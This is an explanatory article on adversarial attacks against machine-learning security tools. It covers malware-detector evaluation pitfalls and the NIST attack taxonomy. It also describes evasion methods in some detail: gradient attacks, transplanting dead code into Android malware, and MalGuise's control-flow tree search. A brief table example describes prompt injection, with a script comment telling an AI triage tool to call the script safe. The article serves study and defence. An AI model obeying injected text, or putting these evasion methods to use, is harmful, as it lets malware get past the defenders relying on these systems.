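# Adversarial attacks on AI used in cybersecurity, and how they make unreliable models less reliable

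## Adversarial inputs and the AI systems used in cyber defence

Companies and governments use machine learning to spot malicious software, break-ins and fraudulent email. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system fail, usually with an adversarial input, which is an input crafted to make an AI system give a wrong or harmful output. The input can be a program, an email or a stretch of network traffic. Now that language models process security alerts, it can also be a sentence in a log file.

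Defensive AI makes many mistakes even without adversarial inputs. One cause is the low base rate of attacks, meaning that usually only a tiny share of all inputs is malicious. Another is concept drift, the change over time in malicious and harmless data, which makes a trained model less accurate.

### One file, one score, one threshold

A detector is a model that scores an input, such as a Windows program attached to an email, and raises an alarm if the score is above a set threshold. Researchers often use a public detector called EMBER. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, released the original with data on 1.1 million files, and Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, rebuilt it on 3.2 million newer files. EMBER is a static detector, which judges a file without running it. A dynamic detector runs the file and records its behaviour, such as the sequence of requests it makes to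 the operating system.

Software first takes the file apart and writes down its features. These include:

- the file's size and the fields of its header, such as the timestamp
- the functions that the program borrows from Windows (its "imports")
- the name and size of each section
- the text strings inside, with counts of things like web addresses
- how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and how random the bytes look (their entropy).

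The model needs a fixed-length row of numbers, but programs can import an unlimited number of different function names. EMBER handles this with the "hashing trick", a fixed formula that assigns every name to one of a set number of slots (1,024 for imported functions in the original version). In the 2024 version, each file becomes 2,568 numbers. Two files with the same numbers get the same score, however different they are in other ways.

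The numbers then pass through a few hundred decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a small positive or negative value. Training adds the trees one at a time, building each to correct the errors of the trees before it. The values add up to a score $s(x)$ for the file $x$, and the detector raises an alarm when $s(x) > t$, where $t$ is the threshold.

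The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering $t$ raises both, so neither rate means much without the other. Joyce and colleagues' detector catches 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. Their test set holds 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files, so at this setting the detector raises about 3,000 false alarms and misses about 16,700 malicious files.

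Joyce and colleagues note that many tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than one false alarm per thousand harmless files. Lowering the false positive rate also lowers the detection rate. For the original EMBER model, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) cites a detection rate above 98.2% at 1% false positives and above 92.99% at 0.1%. These figures slightly overstate the model's ability, since Anderson and Roth called their own dataset relatively easy because they had labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products did. The threshold $t$ also determines how much work an attacker must do, because a malicious file can evade detection by scoring no higher than $t$, even if parts of it still look suspicious.

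### What an attacker can change

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can alter any pixel and still have a valid picture, but changes to security data can more easily make it invalid. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem as finding a change $r$ such that $f(x+r) \neq f(x)$ while $x+r$ stays in the set $D$ of valid inputs, where $f$ is the model's verdict. In security, most of the difficulty is in keeping $x+r$ within $D$.

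Altered malware must still run and do its damage. Changing an arbitrary byte may crash it, and replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads a file changes what the program does. Some changes are still easy, such as adding text to the end of a file. Adding calls to the operating system is much harder, and Rosenberg and colleagues used a purpose-built framework to do it. Attackers face a similar constraint with network intrusion detectors, which score traffic, because the packets must remain valid and the attack they carry must still work.

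Attackers have far more freedom with spam and phishing. They choose the wording, images, links and look of the fake login page, and the main limit is that a human reader must still understand the message and fall for it.

Language models have added another target. Security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, can face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. In AI triage, a language model reads suspicious material and gives or suggests a verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the model starts from one alert, searches the surrounding logs, and either closes the alert or passes it to a human analyst. A closed alert may get no further look. Five common designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts, even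 though nobody was trying to mislead them. The researchers' own redesign cut the miss rate to 3.1%. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 practitioners, reported over-reliance on these models as a central concern.

Much of what a triage model reads comes from the attacker, including email bodies, file names and the strings inside a program. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small test with six synthetic alerts, one of which concerned a suspicious "user agent", the name a program uses to identify itself to a web server. The model correctly closed the alert because the request came from a software build system and nothing else looked wrong, but whoever writes a program can choose its user agent.

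*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) also describes the industry's move from chatbots that answer analysts' questions to more autonomous agents. An agent that responds to incidents might cut a machine off from the network or lock an account. The attacker can change the same text as before, but a wrong output now results in a wrong action. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that manipulation can spread through automated workflows.

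### The NIST taxonomy

The usual vocabulary for adversarial attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition of its report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), separates predictive AI, such as a malware detector, from generative AI, such as a language model. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's access and knowledge.

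Attacks on predictive AI have three possible goals. An attack on integrity makes the system give the answer the attacker wants, such as classifying ransomware as harmless. An attack on availability makes the system useless to its owners, for example by causing a spam filter to block half of the legitimate mail. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions on a model's outputs.

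An attack can come during training or after deployment. The attacker's access can range from control over some of the training data to only the ability to send queries. An important limit in security is that people who slip files into a malware training set often can't choose the labels. Joyce and colleagues, for example, label a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it. The taxonomy's term for poisoning without control over the labels is "clean-label".

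The table lists the main attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report the Cylance, Gmail and Proofpoint cases as real events. The other examples are illustrations.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes a malicious input so that a deployed model passes it as harmless | Researchers found a universal evasion attack on the AI malware detector of the antivirus firm Cylance |
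| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or updates so that the model learns what the attacker wants | Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt what its spam filter learned |
| Model extraction | Queries a model to learn its parameters or to build an imitation | Researchers trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to get past the real one |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | A malware author checks whether a vendor has already trained on his new program |
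| Prompt injection | Plants text that a language model follows as an instruction although it should have treated it as data | A comment inside a malicious script tells an AI triage tool to report the script as safe |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model, dataset or component before the victim obtains it | A security team builds its triage tool on a downloaded model with a hidden trigger |

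Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call it direct if the user types the injected text, and indirect if the text is in a document or web page that the model reads. The indirect form is the bigger worry for defenders, because an intruder can rarely type into the analyst's model but writes a lot of the text that the analyst's tools process.

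Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, which is a strong assumption but useful for testing the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. Grey-box attacks are anything in between. The term "black-box" can mislead, because even this attacker has to know roughly what information the model uses, as Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. For example, adding code that never executes can change the verdict of a static detector but not that of a dynamic one.

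Attackers without inside knowledge can also rely on transfer, where an attack built against one model also works on another. They train a substitute model, use their full knowledge of it to build an attack, and try that attack on the real target. Model extraction therefore matters to defenders even when the model has no value as a trade secret. Exact extraction is impossible, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, and even a functionally equivalent copy generally takes too much computation to obtain. But an evader only needs a substitute that makes similar mistakes. Providers can cap the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but well-resourced attackers can get round both measures.

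The other privacy attacks target the training data. Membership inference often relies on a model fitting its training examples better than new ones, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the record was in the training set. In data reconstruction, attackers try to recover the records themselves, and in property inference they try to learn facts about the whole set, such as the fraction of records with a sensitive attribute. A detector trained on a company's own email or logs could plausibly leak information in these ways, but the examples that Vassilev and colleagues give come mostly from fields like medicine and the census, and evasion and poisoning have a longer history in security.

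The attack success rate is the share of inputs a model would normally catch that get past it after an attacker modifies them. Suppose a detector catches 940 of 1,000 malicious files, and an attacker's changes get 470 of those 940 through. The attack success rate is 50%, while the detection rate across all 1,000 files falls from 94% to 47%. Studies use different denominators, so researchers always need to state theirs. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples so that it resists similar attacks. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences against evasion that have remained effective, though it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

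### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

The National Academies distinguish between AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defence, and a target. Here, "adversarial" refers only to attacks on AI as a target. A phishing email that a criminal writes with a chatbot uses AI as a tool for attack. It is also an adversarial input if the criminal words it to get past an AI filter.

Attackers also do not need AI to make adversarial inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods like cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

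The taxonomy leaves out a model's ordinary inaccuracy and conventional hacking of the computers it runs on. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password can switch the detector off without attacking the model.

It is harder to say whether ordinary obfuscation of malware counts as an adversarial attack. A packer, for example, compresses or encrypts a program and unpacks it when it runs. Malware writers have long used packers to hide code from human analysts and from antivirus software, which recognises known threats by stored patterns called signatures. Packing also changes the input a model receives. Anderson and Roth mention UPX, a common packer, which puts the packed data in a new section and adds an empty one to reserve memory, and sections are among the features that EMBER records.

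By the definition above, a packed file is an adversarial input only if its author meant to fool an AI system, and that is seldom clear from the file itself. Even the author may not know whether they are evading a model, because antivirus products combine signatures, hand-written rules and machine learning, and someone who tests a file against them may learn only whether it got through. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, detected at first. Some of those files may have been aimed at a model, but it is impossible to tell from the count how many. Any estimate of how common adversarial attacks are in practice therefore depends heavily on which files the researchers count as adversarial.

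### Origins in spam filtering

Spammers used adversarial inputs before the research field had a name. They misspelled words that filters associated with spam and padded messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argued that standard methods wrongly treat data as independent of the people analysing it. In spam and intrusion detection, an adversary manipulates the data to evade detection, and a classifier can get worse quickly after deployment.

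They assumed that the adversary had perfect knowledge of the classifier. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn just enough about a classifier to defeat it. They gave efficient algorithms for doing this against linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, and tested them on spam data. Model extraction developed from this idea. Poisoning followed in 2006, with an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

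According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside images around 2005. Defenders responded with software that extracted the text, and spammers then covered the images with random noise.

Adversarial attacks became widely known only after 2013 and 2014, when researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make neural networks mislabel photographs. Many later papers date the field from then, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. Most of the research that followed was about images, even though, as Rosenberg and colleagues remark, real adversaries are far more common in security than in computer vision. They attribute the focus on images partly to the popularity of image recognition and partly to the difficulty of carrying out a complete attack when the altered input still has to work as a program.

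## How security models fail when nobody is attacking them

Adversarial attacks add to the errors that security models already make. Some of these errors come from the models themselves, and others from the data researchers use to train and test them. That data can make a weak detector look strong until a company installs it.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 of the malicious files and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless files, or about 1,000. The company's analysts get roughly 1,095 alarms a day, and only about 9% of them are real.

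Bayes' rule gives the general form. Let $M$ mean that a file is malicious and $A$ that the detector raises an alarm:

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \neg M)\,P(\neg M)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.087$$

Here $P(M)$ is the base rate, $P(A \mid M)$ the detection rate and $P(A \mid \neg M)$ the false positive rate. The result, $P(M \mid A)$, is the precision, or the share of alarms that are real. The base-rate fallacy is judging precision from the detector's accuracy without accounting for how rare attacks are.

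Even if the detector caught all 100 malicious files, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 49%. For 90% of alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 95,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to a small site with a few dozen computers. Axelsson assumes that the site writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if the detector catches all 20 of those records, only 66% of its alarms are real when the false positive rate is 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, the rate in the example above, about 2% are real.

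Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Analysts who have learned to ignore a detector will also ignore it when it is right, so a high false positive rate can lead to missed attacks.

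The same arithmetic can make a test result misleading. Half of the files in the EMBER2024 test set are malicious, so when Joyce and colleagues set their detector to a 1% false positive rate, about 99% of its alarms were real. If the detector had the same detection and false positive rates at the company above, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

Some security data has a higher base rate. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) collects estimates that put malware at between 6% and 18.8% of Android apps, and cites research in which most desktop software downloads were malicious. With 10% malware, about 99% of the example detector's alarms would be real. The problem is worst in network traffic and system logs, where nearly everything is harmless.

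The false positive rate can also change between the laboratory and a live network. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) note in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that researchers may choose a threshold using their test data, and that real traffic varies so much that the same balance of errors can be hard to achieve in practice. In the example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would double the false alarms and roughly halve the share of alarms that are real.

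### Concept drift and the tests that hide it

Many papers on malware detection report a single number, the F1 score. It combines precision ($P$) with recall ($R$), which is another name for the detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, although some researchers multiply it by 100. It is low if either precision or recall is low. The detector in the example has a recall of 0.95 but a precision of 0.087, so its F1 is only 0.16.

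Researchers have published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues suspected the tests were too easy, and tried two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN looks for features such as web addresses and calls to Android functions, and MaMaDroid models which functions call which.

Researchers often test a model with ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the data, divide it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. This works well for photographs of cats, which look much the same from year to year, but malware comes in families of closely related programs, and new families keep appearing. Shuffling puts a few members of almost every family into the training data, including families that did not yet exist when the older files appeared. The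 test then overstates how well the detector recognises new malware, because the detector has already seen close relatives of the files it is tested on.

A real detector has to learn from the past and judge the future. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore also trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They varied the share of malware as well:

| Test | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN (F1) | MaMaDroid (F1) |
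|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| In time order | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| In time order | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The last row is the realistic one, since roughly 10% of Android apps are malicious. The second row shows how an unrealistic base rate can hide drift almost completely. If 90% of the apps in a test are malware, a detector that flags every app gets an F1 of 0.95. With 10% malware, the same detector gets 0.18. MaMaDroid's best published result, an F1 of 0.99, came from a test with 86% malware.

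More recent detectors still decay quickly. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about an evasion attack, also measured how seven Android detectors performed on unmodified apps over time. On a scale of 0 to 100, their F1 averaged 80.4 in the first month after training and 26.7 over three years, so in some months it was even lower than 26.7. Monthly retraining raised the three-year average to 49.8, but the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also warns that retrained detectors may not perform consistently.

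In McFadden and colleagues' study, a high score in the first month did not mean a detector would keep performing well. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) had the highest initial score but the lowest three-year average, 23.5, while the detector with the lowest initial score had the highest average, 36.0. A company that chose between them using a fresh test set would have picked the wrong one for long-term use without retraining.

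Windows malware changes quickly too. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used samples from March to December 2024, with between 81 and 126 families in each month. Between 27% and 50% of a month's families were absent from the month before, so each month's sample was a poor guide to the next. Some of these may have been old families that had skipped a month, so the figures don't measure how quickly criminals write new malware. The study had no dates for its harmless files and treated harmless software as unchanging, so it could not measure drift in harmless software.

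According to a figure cited in *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020), 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

Drift overlaps with attack because, as McFadden and colleagues point out, malware authors change their programs partly to avoid detection. Some of the decay in these measurements is therefore probably evasion, but it would be hard to say how much, because a new version of a program may both add functions and get past a detector.

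*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that industry partners still see malware circulating years after it first appeared. This complicates even time-ordered tests, because the date an app was built may be a poor guide to when users encountered it. A detector can also score well on a single time-ordered test because of the years chosen. Chow and colleagues trained a detector called MalScan on one year of apps and tested it on the next, using the same dataset each time. Its average F1 was 0.42 when trained on apps from 2015 and 0.83 when trained on apps from 2017. They recommend averaging over several periods, and McFadden and colleagues did so with two.

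### Late and disputed labels

A detector learns from files already labelled malicious or harmless. Experts would take far too long to examine hundreds of thousands of files, so researchers usually count how many of the antivirus products on VirusTotal flag each one. The labels therefore depend on other detectors' results, which change over time.

When a new threat appears, antivirus companies often give it a vague label at first and replace it as they learn more. Ceschin and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels may take 20 or 30 days to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate of about a year for antivirus verdicts to become stable, and they left out newer apps partly for this reason. Under either estimate, defenders who train a model on last week's files may be using wrong labels, but if they wait for the labels to settle, the malware they train on is already out of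 date.

Researchers also disagree about how many products must flag a file before it counts as malware. The threshold was more than 40 for the original EMBER but five for EMBER2024. Pendlebury and colleagues required four for Android apps and counted an app as harmless only if no product flagged it. They dropped everything in between, about 13% of the apps in AndroZoo, the public collection they used.

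Dropping disputed files makes the labels more reliable, but those files are often the hard cases. McFadden and colleagues compared thresholds of two and four products for labelling a file as malware. The stricter threshold cut the misclassification rate for 2022 malware from 63.8% to 46.9%, because it removed malware that few products could recognise. A company can't drop such files from its incoming email. Arp and colleagues therefore say researchers should never remove files with uncertain labels from a test set, although they can clean the training data or use methods that tolerate some wrong labels.

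Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two antivirus products, citing earlier research that found it to be the lowest stable choice. They calculate that a threshold of four leaves out more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one product has flagged. But a low threshold lets in more false positives, and the detector then learns from the antivirus products' mistakes. No threshold seems to avoid both problems.

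Some datasets use even rougher labels. Researchers have assumed, for example, that every app from an official store is harmless. Ceschin and colleagues object that attackers sometimes hide malware in apps from trusted sources, and a model trained on those apps will learn that some malicious behaviour is normal.

### Shortcuts

Even with perfect labels, a model may learn to rely on features that separate the malicious training examples from the harmless ones but have nothing to do with malice. Arp and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector whose training data contains many attacks from one range of internet addresses. The detector may learn to flag that range rather than recognize attacks, and still do well on test data with the same pattern. It would then miss attacks from anywhere else and raise alarms about innocent users in that range.

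Chow and colleagues collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from other app markets. They built a training set in which all the harmless apps came from one of these two sources and all the malicious apps from the other. Five detectors trained on it got F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.94 on new apps arranged the same way. When the researchers swapped the sources in the test set, the scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.08, because the detectors had mostly learned to tell which market an app came from.

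This was an artificial experiment, but real datasets have a similar imbalance. In APIGraph, a widely used Android dataset, nearly all the harmless apps appear on Google Play, while about 82% of the malware appears in VirusShare, a malware collection. Chow and colleagues found that detectors consistently scored higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent, another dataset covering the same years. They suspect the sources are part of the reason. APIGraph's malware may also be easier to recognise, because 15 antivirus products had to flag an app for it to count as malware, compared with four for Transcendent.

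Differences in date can produce the same effect. If the malware in a dataset is older than the harmless apps, a model can do well by checking for functions that Android introduced in between. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require harmless and malicious test files to come from the same period.

Taking malicious and benign apps from the same market stops a detector from using the market as a shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will work on apps from other markets. When Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on Google Play apps, it scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from the other markets. A company that buys a detector trained on somebody else's data faces the same risk.

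Shortcuts are hard to notice because the test set usually contains them too. Arp and colleagues recommend explanation tools, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a verdict, so an expert can see whether the model relies on something irrelevant. They add that what counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. An app's origin might be useful evidence in a product meant to judge reputation, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model recognises malicious code.

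Good researchers make these mistakes regularly. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from ten years of leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, including inaccurate labels, shortcuts and neglect of the base rate. Every paper had at least three. Warnings were available. Sommer and Paxson, for example, discussed guidelines for sound evaluation in 2010. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still tells researchers to read the list of pitfalls before they design an experiment. The detectors in the 30 papers may still work, but their published accuracy is probably closer to an upper limit than to what a customer should expect.

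### Language models in security work

A security team can use a general-purpose language model without first collecting labelled malware, which avoids some of the problems above. It brings others.

One way security models fail without an attacker is by inventing findings, or hallucinating. A language model produces text that plausibly follows from what it has read, and a confident incident report can be plausible even if the logs don't support it. The model might cite a log entry that doesn't exist, or link a harmless script to a known criminal group. An analyst can check such claims against the logs, but this takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

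A language model's answers can also vary between runs. The model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so an analyst who submits the same borderline alert twice may get two different verdicts. The differences can grow in an agent that searches logs, because the results of its first search determine what it looks for next. A detector like EMBER always gives the same file the same score, so its mistakes are at least repeatable.

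Finally, the model may lack context. A login from abroad at three in the morning looks suspicious without the information that the employee is travelling. A more dangerous case is an administrator command that looks routine but is part of an intrusion visible only in another machine's logs. Giving the model more logs helps only if it finds the relevant line among thousands.

A triage model's error rate depends heavily on how engineers set it up, and its misses add to the detector's. If a model with the 40.4% miss rate of the best common design in Tsegai and colleagues' tests triaged the alarms in the example at the start of this section, it would wrongly close about 38 of the 95 real ones. The company would then catch only 57 of its 100 malicious files. With the 3.1% miss rate of the researchers' own design, it would catch 92. These figures are only illustrative, since the researchers tested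 on different alerts, but they show that a good detector can't make up for poor triage.

The model also has to close most of the 1,000 false alarms, or it saves no work. The easiest way to close more of them is to dismiss doubtful cases, which raises the number of missed attacks. The model's miss rate should therefore be reported with its false positive rate, as with a detector.

Surveys give a broader but less exact picture. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 security and IT professionals surveyed by the SANS Institute, a security training company. Of these, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The main complaints were false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and hallucinations.

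About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Only 30% were confident in letting AI confirm a real threat without human review, compared with 49% for classifying threats.

The 63% is the share of respondents who have seen significant problems, not an error rate, and the survey covers AI tools in general, not only language models. Part of the increase may come from heavier use, since the share of respondents using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in the same year. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor whom Bromiley quotes, thinks AI's faults have become visible because teams now use it on a larger scale, not because it has got worse. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, which sell AI security products.

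Many respondents may not know how often their tools fail. Only 25% said their organisation tracks recall, and 17% said it tracks the false positive rate as a formal metric. The most common measure of success, cited by 45%, was time and money saved. A triage model that wrongly closes real alerts would do well on that measure.

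## Disguising malware from a detector

An attacker whose malware gets caught wants a version that does the same damage but scores no higher than the detector's threshold. The white-box case is the easiest to analyse because the attacker knows exactly how each feature affects the score.

### Following the gradient

Let $x$ be the row of numbers that the detector computes from a file, $s(x)$ the score and $t$ the threshold. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

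$$\min_{\delta \in \Omega} \; s(x+\delta)$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of permitted changes. The attack succeeds if $s(x+\delta) \le t$. In research on images, $\Omega$ usually limits how far each number may move, since people don't notice small changes to pixels.

If the score varies smoothly, its gradient $\nabla s(x)$ tells the attacker how fast the score rises as each feature increases. Projected gradient descent then repeats one step:

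$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla s(x_k))\big)$$

Every feature moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the score. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any feature that has moved further than a limit $\varepsilon$ from its original value.

Suppose a toy detector adds up three weighted features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm above 1.8:

| | Weight | Original file | After two steps | With added text only |
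|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the bytes | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Imports for injecting code into other programs | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary text strings | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **2.7** | **1.7** | **1.8** |

The gradient of a linear detector is its list of weights. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each step lowers the score by $0.1 \times (2.0 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 0.5$. Two steps lower the score from 2.7 to 1.7, which is low enough to pass. A third step would exceed the limit, so the projection would undo it. No feature has changed by more than 0.2, but the small changes add up, and a real detector has thousands of features to change.

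The method doesn't work directly on decision trees like those in EMBER. Their score jumps at the cut-off of each yes-or-no question and is flat in between, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, uses a search instead. For each feature the attacker controls, the search tries values just above and just below the cut-offs within reach and keeps the value that gives the lowest score. It goes through all these features three times.

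### From feature vector to working program

The toy attack produced a row of numbers, but the attacker needs a program. Making the bytes less random might require unpacking code the attacker had packed to hide it. Removing the injection imports might stop the malware from injecting code. There may be no working malware with the features 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the rows of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. With an image, an attacker can follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels. With software this usually fails, because the step from program to numbers discards information and has no usable gradient. They list four constraints that an attack on real objects has to meet:

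- **Available transformations.** The attacker needs changes that a tool can make automatically, such as adding code.
- **Preserved behaviour.** The new version must still do what the old one did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers either run tests or use changes that are safe by design.
- **Plausibility.** The result should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
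- **Survival of preprocessing.** The change must still be there after the defender has cleaned up the input, for example by removing code that can never run.

The last column of the table shows a more realistic attack on the toy detector. The attacker leaves the code unchanged and adds ordinary text to the end of the file until the third feature reaches 0.8, which lowers the score to 1.8. This change is three times as large as $\varepsilon$ allowed but much easier to make, so the size of a change is a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

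Real changes also have side effects. The added text makes the file as a whole less random, so the first feature might fall to 0.8 and the score to 1.6. But if the text needed a new section, and the detector associated extra sections with malware, the score could go up. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the modified program as

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

where $z$ is the original program, $T$ the sequence of changes, $\varphi$ the step from program to numbers, $\delta^*$ the change the attacker planned and $\eta$ the side effects. Attackers generally can't calculate $\eta$ in advance, so they have to search. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real programs can exist only if one exists in the feature space. The reverse doesn't hold, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes that success rates measured in the feature space systematically overestimate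 what an attacker can achieve.

Even so, Pierazzi and colleagues met all four constraints with an attack on DREBIN, the linear Android detector. They took the 500 features that DREBIN treats as the strongest signs of a harmless app, and for each one cut up to five working pieces of code out of real harmless apps. They transplanted these pieces into malware behind a condition that is always false, so the new code never runs and the malware behaves as before. Analysis software has difficulty resolving the condition, so a tool that removes dead code leaves the transplanted code in place. To keep the apps inconspicuous, they allowed each piece to add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

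The attack succeeded on every malicious app that DREBIN had detected, excluding those on which the transplant software crashed. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The attack also defeated Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that attackers have to change more features. The attackers did have to change more, but the finished apps differed little in things like size, because one piece of real code adds many features. Sec-SVM also caught fewer of the 5,952 unmodified malicious apps in the test set than DREBIN did (4,108 compared with 5,330).

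### Tree search over a program's structure

Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes MalGuise, a black-box attack on Windows detectors. The attacker knows roughly what kind of features the detector uses and can submit files to it. In one version the detector returns a score, and in a stricter version it returns only a verdict.

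MalGuise changes a program's control-flow graph, a map in which the points are blocks of instructions and the arrows are the possible jumps between them. It splits a block that calls a function into three parts and moves the middle part, which contains the call, elsewhere in the file, adding a jump there and a jump back. It also pads the moved part with instructions that cancel each other out, such as adding one and then subtracting it. This alters the points and the arrows, and the attack needs both changes. Against the two detectors that analyse these graphs, padding alone or splitting alone succeeded less than 5% of the time.

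The possible combinations are unlimited because the attacker can split the same call repeatedly and vary the padding. To search them, MalGuise uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The original file is the root of a tree, and each branch adds one change. The software tries a branch, tests the result on the detector and rates the branch higher if the detector's score drops. After 40 rounds, it keeps the best change and starts again from there. It makes at most six changes, though most successful files needed far fewer.

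With the detectors set to 1% false positives, MalGuise got past the two graph-based detectors, MalGraph and Magic, with 97.5% and 99.3% of the malware they had originally detected. Against MalConv, which reads raw bytes, its success rate was only 34.4%, but this rose to 97.8% when the researchers restricted the padding to the 25 most successful types of instruction. Hiding the score from the attacker made little difference, with success rates of 96.8% against MalGraph, 99.3% against Magic and 95.2% against MalConv. The packer UPX got at most 3.3% of detected malware past any of the three at the same false positive setting.

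A stricter false positive rate helped the attacker because it raises the detection threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to lower the malware's score as far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack success rate against MalConv was 97.4% even without the better padding.

Some of the disguised files no longer worked properly. Ling and colleagues ran a tenth of the files that had evaded detection in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and compared their requests to the operating system with those of the originals. About 92% behaved the same. Against MalGraph, the attack therefore turned roughly 90% of detected malware into working files that evaded detection. Many of the failures were programs that keep data after the official end of the file, because MalGuise can disturb that data.

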